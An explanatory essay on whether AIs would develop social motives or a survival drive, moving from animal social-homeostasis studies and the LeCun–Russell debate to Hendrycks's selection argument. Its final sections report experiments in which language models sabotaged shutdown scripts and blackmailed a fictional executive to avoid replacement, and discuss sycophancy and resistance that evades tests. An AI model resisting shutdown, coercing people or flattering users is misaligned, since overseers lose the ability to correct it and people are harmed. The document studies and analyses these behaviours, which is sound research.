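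Their argument is better at explaining why humans have friends than at predicting that an AI would. Yudkowsky and Soares's machine, which estimates what each relationship is worth, has the same difficult problem to solve but could use far more computing power. Some of the difficulty would remain because the machine would still lack information, such as whether a partner will be honest next year. But it could also use shortcuts without coming to value the other party.

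### The advantages of living together

Relatedness and reciprocity explain why an animal might care about others, but they don't fully explain why it would want company when nobody needs help. Part of the reason is that living in a group has other advantages. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, mention that animals in groups are safer from predators, use less energy, and can share parenting and the search for food. If a hawk takes one bird from a flock of fifty, each bird has a 2% chance of being taken, a protection that a lone bird lacks.

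Humans have stronger reasons than most animals to need company. A child depends on others for food for many years, and human mothers often have another baby before the last one can feed itself. Fathers, grandmothers and older children help feed them. A baby who could hold the attention of several people, not just its mother, would have had a better chance of surviving.

People also survive on knowledge they could not have discovered alone. Bitter cassava, a root that feeds whole populations, releases cyanide unless cooks prepare it properly. Preparation can take days, and skipping a step may do no obvious harm until years later. A person who had to work this out alone would probably fail, but a child who stays near competent adults can copy them.

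An animal gets many of these benefits only if it is already in company when it needs them. A mouse that looked for its group only after seeing an owl would be too late, and a child can't know in advance which lesson will matter. A motive that makes isolation unpleasant in itself solves this problem by bringing the animal back before anything goes wrong.

### How a brain keeps track of company

Gillian Matthews and Kay Tye proposed in 2019 that brains regulate social contact much as they regulate food and water. *Individual differences in social homeostasis* describes their model, whose parts resemble those of a thermostat. The senses detect how much contact the animal is getting, a control centre compares this with a set point, and a third system drives the animal to correct any difference. A deficit signal should rise when contact falls short and fall once the animal has had enough company.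 The set point can move after extreme or prolonged isolation.

Liu and colleagues looked for this mechanism in mice. They used adult females, because fighting and mating would have complicated the results in males. They separated sisters that had shared a cage, kept them alone for up to five days, and measured how much time they spent together when reunited. Mice isolated for longer sought more contact, although the effect levelled off after five days. An hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days. The effect appeared in all six strains they tested but was much stronger in some, which suggests that genes influence how much a mouse minds being alone.

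They then recorded activity in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that also helps control hunger and thirst. One group of neurons was active while a mouse was alone and went quiet when another mouse arrived. A different group was active only during the reunion. Most of the reunion neurons are of a type that inhibits other neurons, and some connect directly to the isolation neurons, so they could signal that the mouse has had enough company.

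Liu and colleagues tested this by using light to switch the neurons on and off. Activating the isolation neurons made mice that already had company seek more contact. The mice also avoided a chamber where this happened, as one would expect if the signal is unpleasant. Silencing the same neurons in isolated mice reduced their interest in others. Activating the reunion neurons in isolated mice also reduced their interest, and the mice preferred the chamber where this happened. But silencing the reunion neurons did not make mice seek more contact. Liu and colleagues may have missed some of the relevant neurons, or mice may have other ways of registering that they have had enough contact.

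The signal depends heavily on touch. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider, but not touch them, were as eager for contact after three days as mice that had been completely alone. In the strain that reacted most strongly to isolation, running thirty times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth made isolated mice less eager for company, but a bare tunnel did not. The cloth also reduced activity in more than 90% of the isolation neurons that Liu and colleagues recorded. Selection had tied the desire for company to a sensation that usually comes from other mice. Cloth can supply some of that sensation, although it can't protect a mouse from predators or help raise its young.

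Other experiments complicate the comparison with hunger. Liu and colleagues found that isolated mice lost weight and that isolation activated neurons that suppress appetite, but *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation* reports that isolated mice ate more. The regulation of social contact also seems to work properly only for a while, whereas thirst doesn't normally turn into a dislike of water. *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* reports that animals generally seek more contact after isolation of up to a week, but that harmful effects emerge after about two weeks and get worse with time.

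### Ten hours without people

Mice cannot report whether they are lonely, but people can, and *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger* (Tomova and colleagues, 2020) describes a comparable experiment on 40 healthy adults with active social lives. Each spent ten hours alone, from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m., without email, social media or fiction. On another day they went ten hours without food. After each session they lay in a brain scanner and looked at pictures of their favourite social activities, their favourite foods, and flowers.

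Of the 40, 36 felt lonelier at the end of the day alone than at the start, although they had known exactly when it would end. Tomova and colleagues studied a part of the midbrain that responds when people crave food or drugs, focusing on the spots within it that reacted most to rewards and novelty in each person. These spots responded more to pictures of food after fasting than after isolation, and more to pictures of social activities after isolation than after fasting.

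The result is less clear than the title suggests. When Tomova and colleagues analyzed the whole anatomical region instead of selected spots, they found the expected difference for food but no significant difference for social pictures. They had also scanned everyone after an ordinary day, and isolation didn't significantly increase the midbrain response to social pictures compared with that day. The clearest change was a weaker response to food. They suggest that going without something may narrow the brain's interest to the missing thing rather than strengthen that interest.

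They also trained a program to distinguish pictures of food from pictures of flowers using people's midbrain activity after fasting. Using midbrain activity after isolation, the same program distinguished social pictures from flowers with 54% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was 53% after an ordinary day, so this is weak evidence of a special state of social hunger. Elsewhere in the brain, craving food and craving company mostly produced different patterns.

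People's reports of what they felt are stronger evidence than the scans, at least for the claim that isolation makes people want company. In *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, loneliness and the desire for contact also rose with each hour alone, but the effect of going without food on hunger was almost twice as large. Tomova and colleagues point out that they didn't test whether their volunteers would pay or work for company. Their volunteers were also unusually sociable, and the lonelier ones craved company less after the day alone. The need varies considerably between people, and chosen solitude can be restful.

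### Clever animals that live alone

Several intelligent animals spend most of their lives alone. Octopuses can open jars and find their way through mazes. In most species, they have no living mother to care for them after hatching, and they spend their short adult lives largely by themselves. Wild adult male orangutans also spend most of their time alone, and LeCun cites the species as proof that intelligence doesn't have to come with a desire to dominate.

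Orangutans are only a partial example of solitary intelligence, because an intelligent adult can live mostly alone but its intelligence develops in company. A young orangutan stays with its mother for seven years or more and learns from her what to eat and how to get at it. Orangutans also descend from apes that may have lived in groups, and captive ones readily learn from people.

Female elephants stay in family groups, where an older female's memory of distant water can save the others in a drought. Chimpanzees form alliances, reconcile after fights, and keep track of who outranks whom. According to the social brain hypothesis, primates evolved large brains mainly to handle social problems like these. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar supported this hypothesis with evidence that primates living in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the brain's outer layer, relative to the rest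 of the brain.

The main alternative, the ecological explanation, is that large brains evolved to help primates get food. A fruit-eating ape has to remember which of thousands of trees will have ripe fruit and when, and some of the best foods have to be extracted from shells. Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species in 2017 and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. This counts against the simplest version of the social brain hypothesis, but overall brain size is a crude measure of intelligence. The two explanations are compatible, since a brain that grew for one purpose can serve the other.

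If the ecological explanation is right, a hard enough environment can produce intelligence in a solitary animal, as it seems to have done in the octopus. If the social explanation is right, group life made primates intelligent, but that doesn't rule out other routes to intelligence. Neither explanation implies that an intelligent mind must want company. An animal could even become intelligent by outwitting rivals it would prefer to avoid.

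A more plausible claim is that *human-level* intelligence depends on society, because each generation starts from what earlier ones learned. An octopus dies too young to pass much on, and its young would not be around to learn it. But building on earlier learning only requires access to other people's knowledge. Humans had to live among others to get that knowledge, whereas a language model can learn from what people wrote without having lived with them.

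### Loyalty and hostility

The history that gave humans affection also gave them reasons to hurt each other. Hamilton expected animals to be gentler with familiar neighbours, who were probably relatives, and harsher with strangers. He cites reports that social animals commonly attack newcomers or force them into the lowest rank, and writes that this hostility "is of course just what we expect". His evidence was mixed. Wasps attacked a nestmate that returned wet and bedraggled, but birds wearing conspicuous rings did not seem to be mistreated.

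Male chimpanzees in the same community groom and support one another. They also sometimes patrol the edge of their territory together and kill chimpanzees from a neighbouring group. Because they attack together, they can kill a lone stranger with little danger to themselves. Some researchers think human generosity and warfare also evolved together, because groups whose members made sacrifices for each other defeated groups whose members didn't. Others doubt that early humans fought often enough for this to have happened.

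Group life also brings rivalry. Where higher rank brings more food or mates, selection can favour a desire for rank, and people may then want status even when it brings them nothing else. Giving an AI human social motives could therefore also give it jealousy, favouritism and resentment, unless its designers managed to separate these from kindness.

### What a trained AI did not inherit

The prover from the laboratory has no kin in the sense that Hamilton's rule requires, because the rule is about genes that spread through reproduction. Hamilton gives clones a relatedness of 1, so a gene for helping a clone spreads whenever the benefit to the clone is greater than the loss to the helper. The prover's copies resemble clones, but its trainers reward correct proofs and do not favour provers whose copies multiply, so there is no reason for this training to make it fond of its copies.

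An AI had no childhood in which it depended on anyone's affection. People supplied its training data and electricity, but it never had to win them over. A human infant who failed to win over its caregivers might have died, and for a very long time natural selection favored infants who succeeded.

The prover also has no body that isolation can harm. Liu and colleagues note that prolonged isolation in humans is associated with anxiety, broken sleep, weaker immunity and a higher risk of heart disease. The prover's processors suffer no comparable effects when nobody logs in for a week, and it has no signal that builds up when company is missing. The researcher Steven Byrnes has tried to model how the brain produces social instincts, partly so that designers could deliberately build something similar.

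The prover has not inherited humans' darker motives either, such as resentment of strangers or the desire for the highest rank. A language model could still learn some of these motives, along with the kinder ones, from its training text.

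## Whether a survival drive requires natural selection

Animals that fear death inherited the fear from ancestors it helped survive. If natural selection is the only source of such a motive, an AI that nobody bred for survival shouldn't mind being switched off, however intelligent it becomes. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued along these lines in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019).

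### Intelligence without instincts

LeCun and Zador think people confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate because the two went together in our ancestors. Among violent primates, intelligence helped individuals gain rank and reproduce. But intelligence is a means, like horns or sharp claws, and doesn't determine what an animal wants. Those wants are instincts that evolved through natural selection. AI systems never went through natural selection, so in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled", and people can choose the goals that intelligence serves.

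LeCun and Zador also point to other clever animals. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear ranking. Among orangutans, females don't seek dominance and males fight only occasionally, over females. This is reasonable evidence that a clever animal need not want to rule others, but it provides little evidence about survival, because an orangutan with no interest in rank will still flee a tiger.

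### The 2019 exchange

When LeCun posted the article online, Stuart Russell replied with the example of a coffee-fetching robot that switches off a human who might interfere. The robot has no instincts, so if the example works, something can act to preserve itself without being a product of natural selection.

LeCun didn't dispute the example, but he thought nobody competent would build such a robot. He argued that the robot's reason to stay on would disappear once the coffee arrived. Designers would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without terms that protect people, and incompetent not to keep a way of adding more terms later. He compared this to building cars without brakes. If the safeguards failed, people could attack the machine physically or build a second machine solely to neutralise it. He expected the second machine to win every time if the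 two had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

He also claimed that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than built-in ones do, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate others. This argument is weak because an orangutan might gain very little from dominating others, or may be unable to plan far enough ahead to see what it would gain.

Zador added that a robot that attacked people would risk retaliation. If it were too powerful for retaliation to threaten it, he said, it would have countless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

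The participants then argued about Facebook. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this supported his side, because skilled engineers had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the episode unremarkable. He said nobody can predict every effect of an objective, so people have to update objectives when bad effects appear, much as they update laws.

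But Facebook's engineers could change their system because it did nothing to stop them. An agent that reasons as Bostrom expects has an instrumental reason to preserve its goals, so it might resist the corrections LeCun relies on. LeCun's approach is more convincing if designers find the mistake while the agent is too weak to interfere, or if they give it a goal that makes it accept corrections. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, raised the related concern that mistakes in an agent's objectives do limited, local damage when the agent is weak, but more powerful agents are better at exploiting them and may leave little time to respond.

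Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout), who worked on the theorems about randomly chosen rewards, complains that the participants never framed the question properly. He thinks they should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, or that an agent learns to seek it. This seems right, because Russell's example doesn't show how often self-preserving behaviour will appear.

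### Whether survival can be a subgoal

Some researchers don't accept that a survival drive can be instrumental. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people give it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that humans don't work this way, since a person you ask for coffee doesn't start accumulating all the world's resources. Her example counts against Hinton's claim that this holds for any such agent, but a person fetching coffee, unlike Russell's robot, also has many other goals.

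The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo thinks survival has to be a system's core goal. In his view, a machine would care about surviving only if it had a body it had to maintain, with parts that depended on each other and on its surroundings. He imagines a robot whose skills fade without use but which can overheat from using them. It might therefore ask to postpone a task. Engineers could presumably build such a robot without natural selection, so even on this account a survival drive wouldn't require it.

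Di Paolo's robot has something like hunger, and he is probably right that language models have nothing comparable. But the coffee robot's reason to disable its off switch doesn't depend on anything like hunger.

### Selection among AI systems

LeCun and Zador's premise might also stop being true. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between companies and between armed forces could subject AI systems to natural selection, which would tend to make them selfish.

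Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, points out that natural selection can happen without genes, as long as individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. AI systems could easily meet these conditions. Companies adapt them to different tasks, developers reuse the data and designs of earlier models, and customers adopt some products and abandon others. Web browsers evolved in a similar way. Users left Internet Explorer for better browsers, and Microsoft eventually based Explorer's replacement on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

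He asks the reader to imagine two kinds of AI, one easy to deactivate and the other so involved in daily operations that deactivating it is inconvenient. Suppose a company has 50 of each. Each year it removes 40% of the first kind and 10% of the second, then fills the gaps by copying the survivors in proportion to their numbers. In the first year, 30 of the first kind and 45 of the second survive, so the second kind's share rises from 50% to 60%. After five years it is about 88%.

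Hendrycks cites the Price equation, a general formula for how traits spread. When copying is exact, the change in a trait's average is

Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*.

*z* is 1 for an entangled AI and 0 for a simple one. *w* is the fraction of each kind that survives the year, 0.9 for entangled AIs and 0.6 for simple ones, and *w̄* is the average of *w*, or 0.75. Cov is the covariance, which measures how much *w* and *z* rise together. In the first year it is 0.075, and dividing that by 0.75 gives 0.1, the same rise of ten percentage points.

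None of these AIs has to *try* to survive. An office might keep its old payroll software for years because replacing it would be a nuisance. Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an AI's information at the expense of others, whatever the AI intends. He says this often includes taking over a task and leaving a person jobless. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also counts it as selfish when an AI helps people develop AIs that are more intelligent but harder for humans to interpret. Selection could favour selfishness in this broad sense without producing anything like a survival drive.

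Selection could produce something closer to a survival drive if AIs differed in how they responded to the prospect of being removed. Hendrycks suggests that an AI might argue that an easy off switch makes it less reliable, or get its operators to depend on it. If such tactics worked, AIs that used them would spread, whether the behavior came from a final goal, an instrumental goal or a habit left over from training.

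Hendrycks expects competition to weaken other restraints too. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it may earn more for its owner. A careful developer can refuse to build the first kind, but may lose customers to a less careful rival. He sees a similar pattern in the history of AI, in which developers accepted a loss of control because newer methods performed better. People could inspect the rules inside IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, while language models have acquired abilities that their developers did not predict.

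### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development can meet the three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, but breeders have made many of them meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the traits.

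A population is domesticated, in their sense, if humans control its reproduction. By this standard AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which models to develop and release. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. But a domesticated population can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could similarly select AIs for their ability to kill.

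Boudry (2025) notes in *The Selfish Machine* that cattle, sheep and pigs still kick and struggle to preserve themselves after thousands of years of domestication. Their wild ancestors already had this instinct, but AI developers don't have to start with anything like it. A language model might still learn to imitate it from human writing.

Boudry and Friederich doubt that competition must make products dangerous, though it could make developers careless. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and governments regulate it. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer despite early fears that competition would erode standards.

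These examples are encouraging mainly for failures that people notice. Plane crashes are widely reported, but an AI could make itself difficult to replace without causing any accident. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has a much wider range of uses than a reactor and is harder to understand, but they point out that breeders managed for centuries without knowing about DNA. They add that breeding could go wrong, as when it reactivated a dormant gene and made crops such as potatoes poisonous.

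### Selecting for what the breeder can see

An AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide any trait they wanted to remove. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it was already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They also see no compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it.

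However, the original tendency could come from instrumental reasoning, which their paper deliberately leaves aside, or from an accident of training. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate models would resist shutdown, and 80 of these do so during testing. If developers reject those 80, only 20 of the remaining 920 would resist. The share falls from 10% to about 2%, but the tests missed the resistance in all 20. If developers keep building new models from the survivors and using the same tests, they may remove obvious resistance while hidden resistance spreads.

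The models in this example don't have to deceive anyone deliberately, since their resistance might appear only in situations that the tests didn't include. Darwin noted that human breeders can select only for external, visible traits, and developers who can't tell why a model behaves well can likewise select only for the behavior they observe.

### Boudry's case against instrumental convergence

Even domesticated AI might preserve itself for instrumental reasons, so Boudry needed a separate argument against this. In a later essay for Human Progress, he argues that instrumental convergence treats artificial goals too much like biological ones. An animal's goals persist across situations because its genes depend on its survival. A chess program has no such goals and won't resist being switched off, even when it is about to win.

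He thinks future AIs can be similar if their makers give them conditional goals, which apply only while they are running and remain subject to further instructions. The recommendation is sensible, but it doesn't show that developers will follow it or that training will produce the goals they intended. The wording of the goal also matters, because a prover whose goal is to prove as many theorems as possible while it is running can prove more by running longer, and so still has a reason to avoid shutdown. That reason disappears if its goal is only to carry out its current instructions and an instruction to stop cancels the earlier ones.

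Boudry also suggests a rule that sets an AI's reward to zero if it resists shutdown. Like a penalty for tampering, this could deter the coffee robot from disabling its switch before setting out, as long as the robot values its reward. But if someone is already reaching for the switch, the robot gets zero whether it resists or not, so it has no reason to cooperate. A negative reward for resisting would solve this, provided the robot expected to be penalized.

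The essay quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's joke that women are an advanced form of intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer. In a footnote, Boudry admits that women still have an instinct for self-preservation and won't let others tamper with their goals. As with the orangutans, the lack of a drive to dominate is weak evidence against a drive to survive.

### What would make selection blind

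Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AIs went feral, meaning that they reproduced without human control. AIs that copied themselves, passed on their differences and competed for computing power or money would undergo blind selection. The ones that resisted removal would tend to leave more copies, even if nobody wanted them to. Copying alone isn't enough for selection. Most computer viruses spread without people's permission, but they don't mutate, so there are no new variants to select from.

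People could also set up such a contest deliberately. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagines a walled park where millions of robots fight for control of a factory, and the winners get to produce more robots like themselves. Boudry considers this reckless, and in the Human Progress essay he says self-replicating AIs should probably be banned.

*Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, similarly distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without their control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three researchers want human control of AI reproduction to be centralised and complete. They expect AI to evolve faster than animals, because an AI could pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design instead of waiting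 for useful mutations.

Partial control of AI reproduction might make later control harder. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports the experts' warning that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select for traits that help AIs escape it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a clean-up program deletes 99% of unauthorised copies, and the 1% it misses are better hidden than the rest. If the survivors can multiply and pass on whatever hid them, the next clean-up will catch a smaller share.

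The main dispute is about how close we are to blind selection among AI systems. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points out that when developers use evolutionary methods to improve AI, people still set the benchmarks and control reproduction. Müller and colleagues, in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), invoke the precautionary principle, which says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. The principle is a better argument for limiting self-replication now than for believing that blind selection is near. Rana and Singh, in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), say that regulators need measurable thresholds and should assess the whole system around a model as well as the model itself.

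Such an assessment would be useful because human control comes in degrees. A laboratory might let software generate variants of the prover, test them and release the highest scorer, with an employee approving each release. If the employee looks only at the score, the selection is still directed, but only towards a high score. Any trait that helps a variant score well will spread, including a tendency to take processors from other projects.

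If humans lost control of AI, selection wouldn't necessarily become blind either. Boudry and Friederich suggest that highly intelligent AIs would plan their own development instead of leaving it to chance. A single AI with no rivals might well do so. But if many AIs compete, the population can change in a way none of them intended, even if each plans carefully, because the ones whose plans involve making more copies of themselves will become more common.

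### Whether the market favours friendly AI

Customers don't usually want an AI that harms them, so market selection should favour friendly behaviour. Domingos expects systems with even a slight edge in serving people to multiply. Hendrycks worries that an AI can also spread merely by appearing useful. When people reward a model for being right, they are rewarding it for saying what they think is right, which can produce sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

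Whether the market favors honest or flattering AI depends partly on how often users discover mistakes. Suppose users are wrong about one question in ten. An honest AI corrects them, and they accept the correction 40% of the time, so they are satisfied with 94% of its answers. A flattering AI always agrees with them, so they are satisfied with 100% of its answers, at least at first. If they later discover 80% of the errors it endorsed and withdraw their approval, its satisfaction rate falls to 92%, below the honest AI's. If they discover only 30%, its rate is 97%, and more people will use it. The market should therefore reward honesty more reliably in software, where a crash exposes a mistake, than in marriage advice, where mistakes are harder to discover.

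Whether selection favours cooperation between AIs depends on what buyers compare. In the earlier example of two AIs that can share lemmas, if only one shares, a laboratory that keeps the AI with the higher individual score will keep the one that withholds. If the laboratory instead compares the total scores of different pairs, it will keep two sharers, which score 6 points together, over a mixed pair, which scores 5. Companies that buy teams of agents may therefore favour cooperation within a team.

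Companies may not want their AI agents to care about anyone outside the company. A company that uses an AI to negotiate with suppliers wants a low price. If the AI cared as much about the supplier as about the company, it might accept a higher price, which would give the company a reason to replace it. The company would still want the AI to be polite and keep its promises, since suppliers can refuse to deal with the company again, but the AI could do this through strategic cooperation, without caring about the suppliers.

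Cooperation between AIs might not extend to people. Like Waser, Hendrycks sees advantages in varied groups, and he accepts that AIs may at first benefit from including humans. He expects that benefit to change once AIs are better at nearly everything, and compares a group of AIs and humans to a jury of adults and toddlers. If he is right, selection could favour AIs that work well with each other and have no use for human colleagues.

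Developers also have little commercial reason to build an AI that needs company. A companion chatbot that tells users it missed them may keep them subscribed, and Hendrycks suggests that some AIs may take on human traits to appeal to people's compassion. But the developer earns nothing extra if the chatbot really is lonely between conversations. If loneliness made it demand attention when nobody was paying, the developer would have a reason to train the loneliness out and keep the affectionate messages.

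## Self-preservation and resource-seeking in trained language models

Several language models have interfered with their own shutdown in experiments, although developers did not select them for survival. Some possible causes lie in their training. Developers first train a model to predict a large amount of text, mostly written by people. They then tune it on examples of good answers and on people's choices between answers. Many finish with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths and programming.

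### Three explanations and what they predict

The model may be imitating human writing, which is full of characters who beg for their lives and includes science fiction about computers that refuse to be turned off. A model that learned to continue such stories might act one out when its own situation resembles the plot. If so, its behaviour should depend on its training text, how dramatic the situation is, and which character it is playing. It might resist shutdown even with no task left to finish.

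Reinforcement learning could produce the same behaviour even if the training text contained no fear of death. A model that earns reward only for finished tasks may learn to get round any obstacle, including a shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, has suggested this as a partial explanation of its own results. If so, resistance to shutdown should grow during reinforcement learning, and the model should treat a shutdown much like a missing file or a locked folder.

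A model might also reason as the coffee robot does, inferring that it can't finish the user's task if it is switched off. If so, it should stop resisting shutdown when shutdown no longer interferes with the task, or when the user makes clear that accepting shutdown matters more than finishing the task. Models that reason better should also make this inference more often.

These explanations can all be true at once. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to reason about obstacles, and a model that imitates a fictional computer may imitate its reasoning too. Their predictions differ most clearly for a model with nothing left to do, which should accept shutdown if it was only protecting its task.

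Imitation can be enough to make a model argue for its own survival. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on short conversations where an AI defended its continued operation, for example by saying that shutdown would lose unfinished work and working relationships. They then tested the models in 36 new scenarios involving shutdown, replacement and similar threats, and a judge model scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. One conversation that scored 8 contained clear arguments for staying on but no refusal or deception. Such arguments are much less concentrated in ordinary training text, and arguing against shutdown is very different from sabotaging it.

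### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. According to Chin, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 runs when it did. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied under the same conditions.

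The instructions in this test conflict because the user wants the problems finished and the shutdown makes that impossible. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt the test, mainly using the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro, to see whether this conflict explained the resistance.

The team counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem. When the instructions gave no advance warning of a shutdown, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. Some of the failures were mild, such as trying to hand in its answers early or save its work. When the user's first message said that a shutdown might come and that the model must allow it, compliance rose to 84%. When the message also said that this took priority over all other instructions, compliance was 100%.

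Gemini's compliance rate stayed at 100% when the team told it that a newer model would replace it and that its files would be wiped. Neither o3 nor o4-mini, another OpenAI model, resisted under the same clear wording. The team then removed the conflict between finishing the task and shutting down by sending the shutdown notice only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time. We would expect this if the models had been protecting their task, and it counts against a strong desire to survive for its own sake. However, even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, which could matter for a system that millions of people use.

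The team could also have missed a weak preference for staying on. They threatened Gemini with deletion only alongside an instruction so clear that Gemini always complied anyway, and they accept that a mild preference remains possible. Palisade's later tests provide some evidence of one, since models resisted shutdown more when told they would never run again.

Palisade also tried stricter wording, which reduced resistance in most models but didn't eliminate it. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rate rose from 93% to 97%, even though the new instruction put shutdown above "literally any other instruction". In the DeepMind team's version of the test, Palisade's clearer wording worked less well than the team's own. The team did not report trying its wording on Grok 4, so it is unclear whether any wording would have stopped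 that model from resisting.

In the comments on the DeepMind report, a critic disputed the diagnosis of ambiguity, arguing that the models did see that avoiding shutdown would help them finish but gave more weight to explicit instructions. On this view, the reasoning would still be a problem because developers can't write an instruction against every harmful act that might help with some task. One of the investigators replied that the models had noticed only that this shutdown would stop this task, which is different from a general habit of self-preservation. The critic answered that a model could reach the general conclusion by making the same inference about many tasks.

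The critic is right by Omohundro's definition, which covers any tendency that appears unless something counteracts it, even if a clear instruction is enough to do so. But one sentence was enough to remove the tendency in Gemini, o3 and o4-mini, which makes it less dangerous than one that persists despite every attempt to remove it.

Some models may have treated getting round the shutdown as the point of the exercise. In a third of the runs where Gemini had no advance warning and failed to comply, its output raised the possibility that the notice was part of the real challenge. With advance warning it failed less often, but its output raised this possibility in 89% of the failures. A model that takes the notice for a puzzle is trying to do what the user wants, but the same misunderstanding on a company's servers could still leave the staff unable to switch it off.

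### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it calls agentic misalignment. Its researchers gave 16 models from several companies an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's email. The model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down later that day. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic as reporting that models from every developer resorted to harmful behaviour "in at least some cases".

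The researchers deliberately closed off less harmful options, for instance by telling the model that the company's decision-makers were unavailable and would not change their minds. The experiment therefore shows what a model can do in such a situation, but the percentages do not estimate how often a model would blackmail someone in a real workplace. Anthropic said it had not seen the behaviour in real use.

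Ambiguous instructions are a weaker explanation here than in the maths test, because telling models not to blackmail anyone reduced the behaviour but didn't stop it. Some models also resorted to blackmail when the threat of replacement was the only pressure on them. That is hard to explain if they were just reasoning from an assigned goal, since a successor could have carried on the work. Imitation explains it more easily, because someone who is about to lose his job and discovers his boss's secret is a familiar character in fiction.

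The models may have realised that the situation was staged, but this probably did not inflate the rates. Chin reports that Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning than when it treated it as a test. A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why it acts, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

The models may only have been playing a part. The Next Web (2026) objects that this defence does little to separate an AI from the role, and it is right about the harm, since the executive receives the threat whether or not the model is acting. But the explanation still matters for prediction, because a model acting out a story should behave differently if it has learned different stories.

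Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested two explanations for such behaviour at Anthropic. Training might have accidentally rewarded it, or gaps in safety training might have left Claude to fall back on what it had learned from ordinary text. They now think the gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 had used chat conversations without tools, so it hadn't prepared the model to act by itself in an office.

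Some of the researchers' evidence involves AI characters. In a related test where the model could sabotage research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers also trained models on fictional stories in which AIs behaved well. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, but combining them with documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

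This supports the imitation explanation but doesn't prove it, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause, as aspirin does for headaches. Kutasov and colleagues also found that misbehaviour fell during reinforcement learning, even in models that had not seen the stories. That is more direct evidence against the reward explanation, at least for Anthropic's mix of training tasks. However, the researchers were assessing their own company's training.

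Claude seems to have learned more from examples of good behaviour that included reasons than from examples of the behaviour alone. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI avoided the bad option reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15% across three tests. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

According to The Next Web, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) has scored zero on the blackmail test. But Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, so their scores are weak evidence of how they behave in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues say that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than later models in situations very different from its training.

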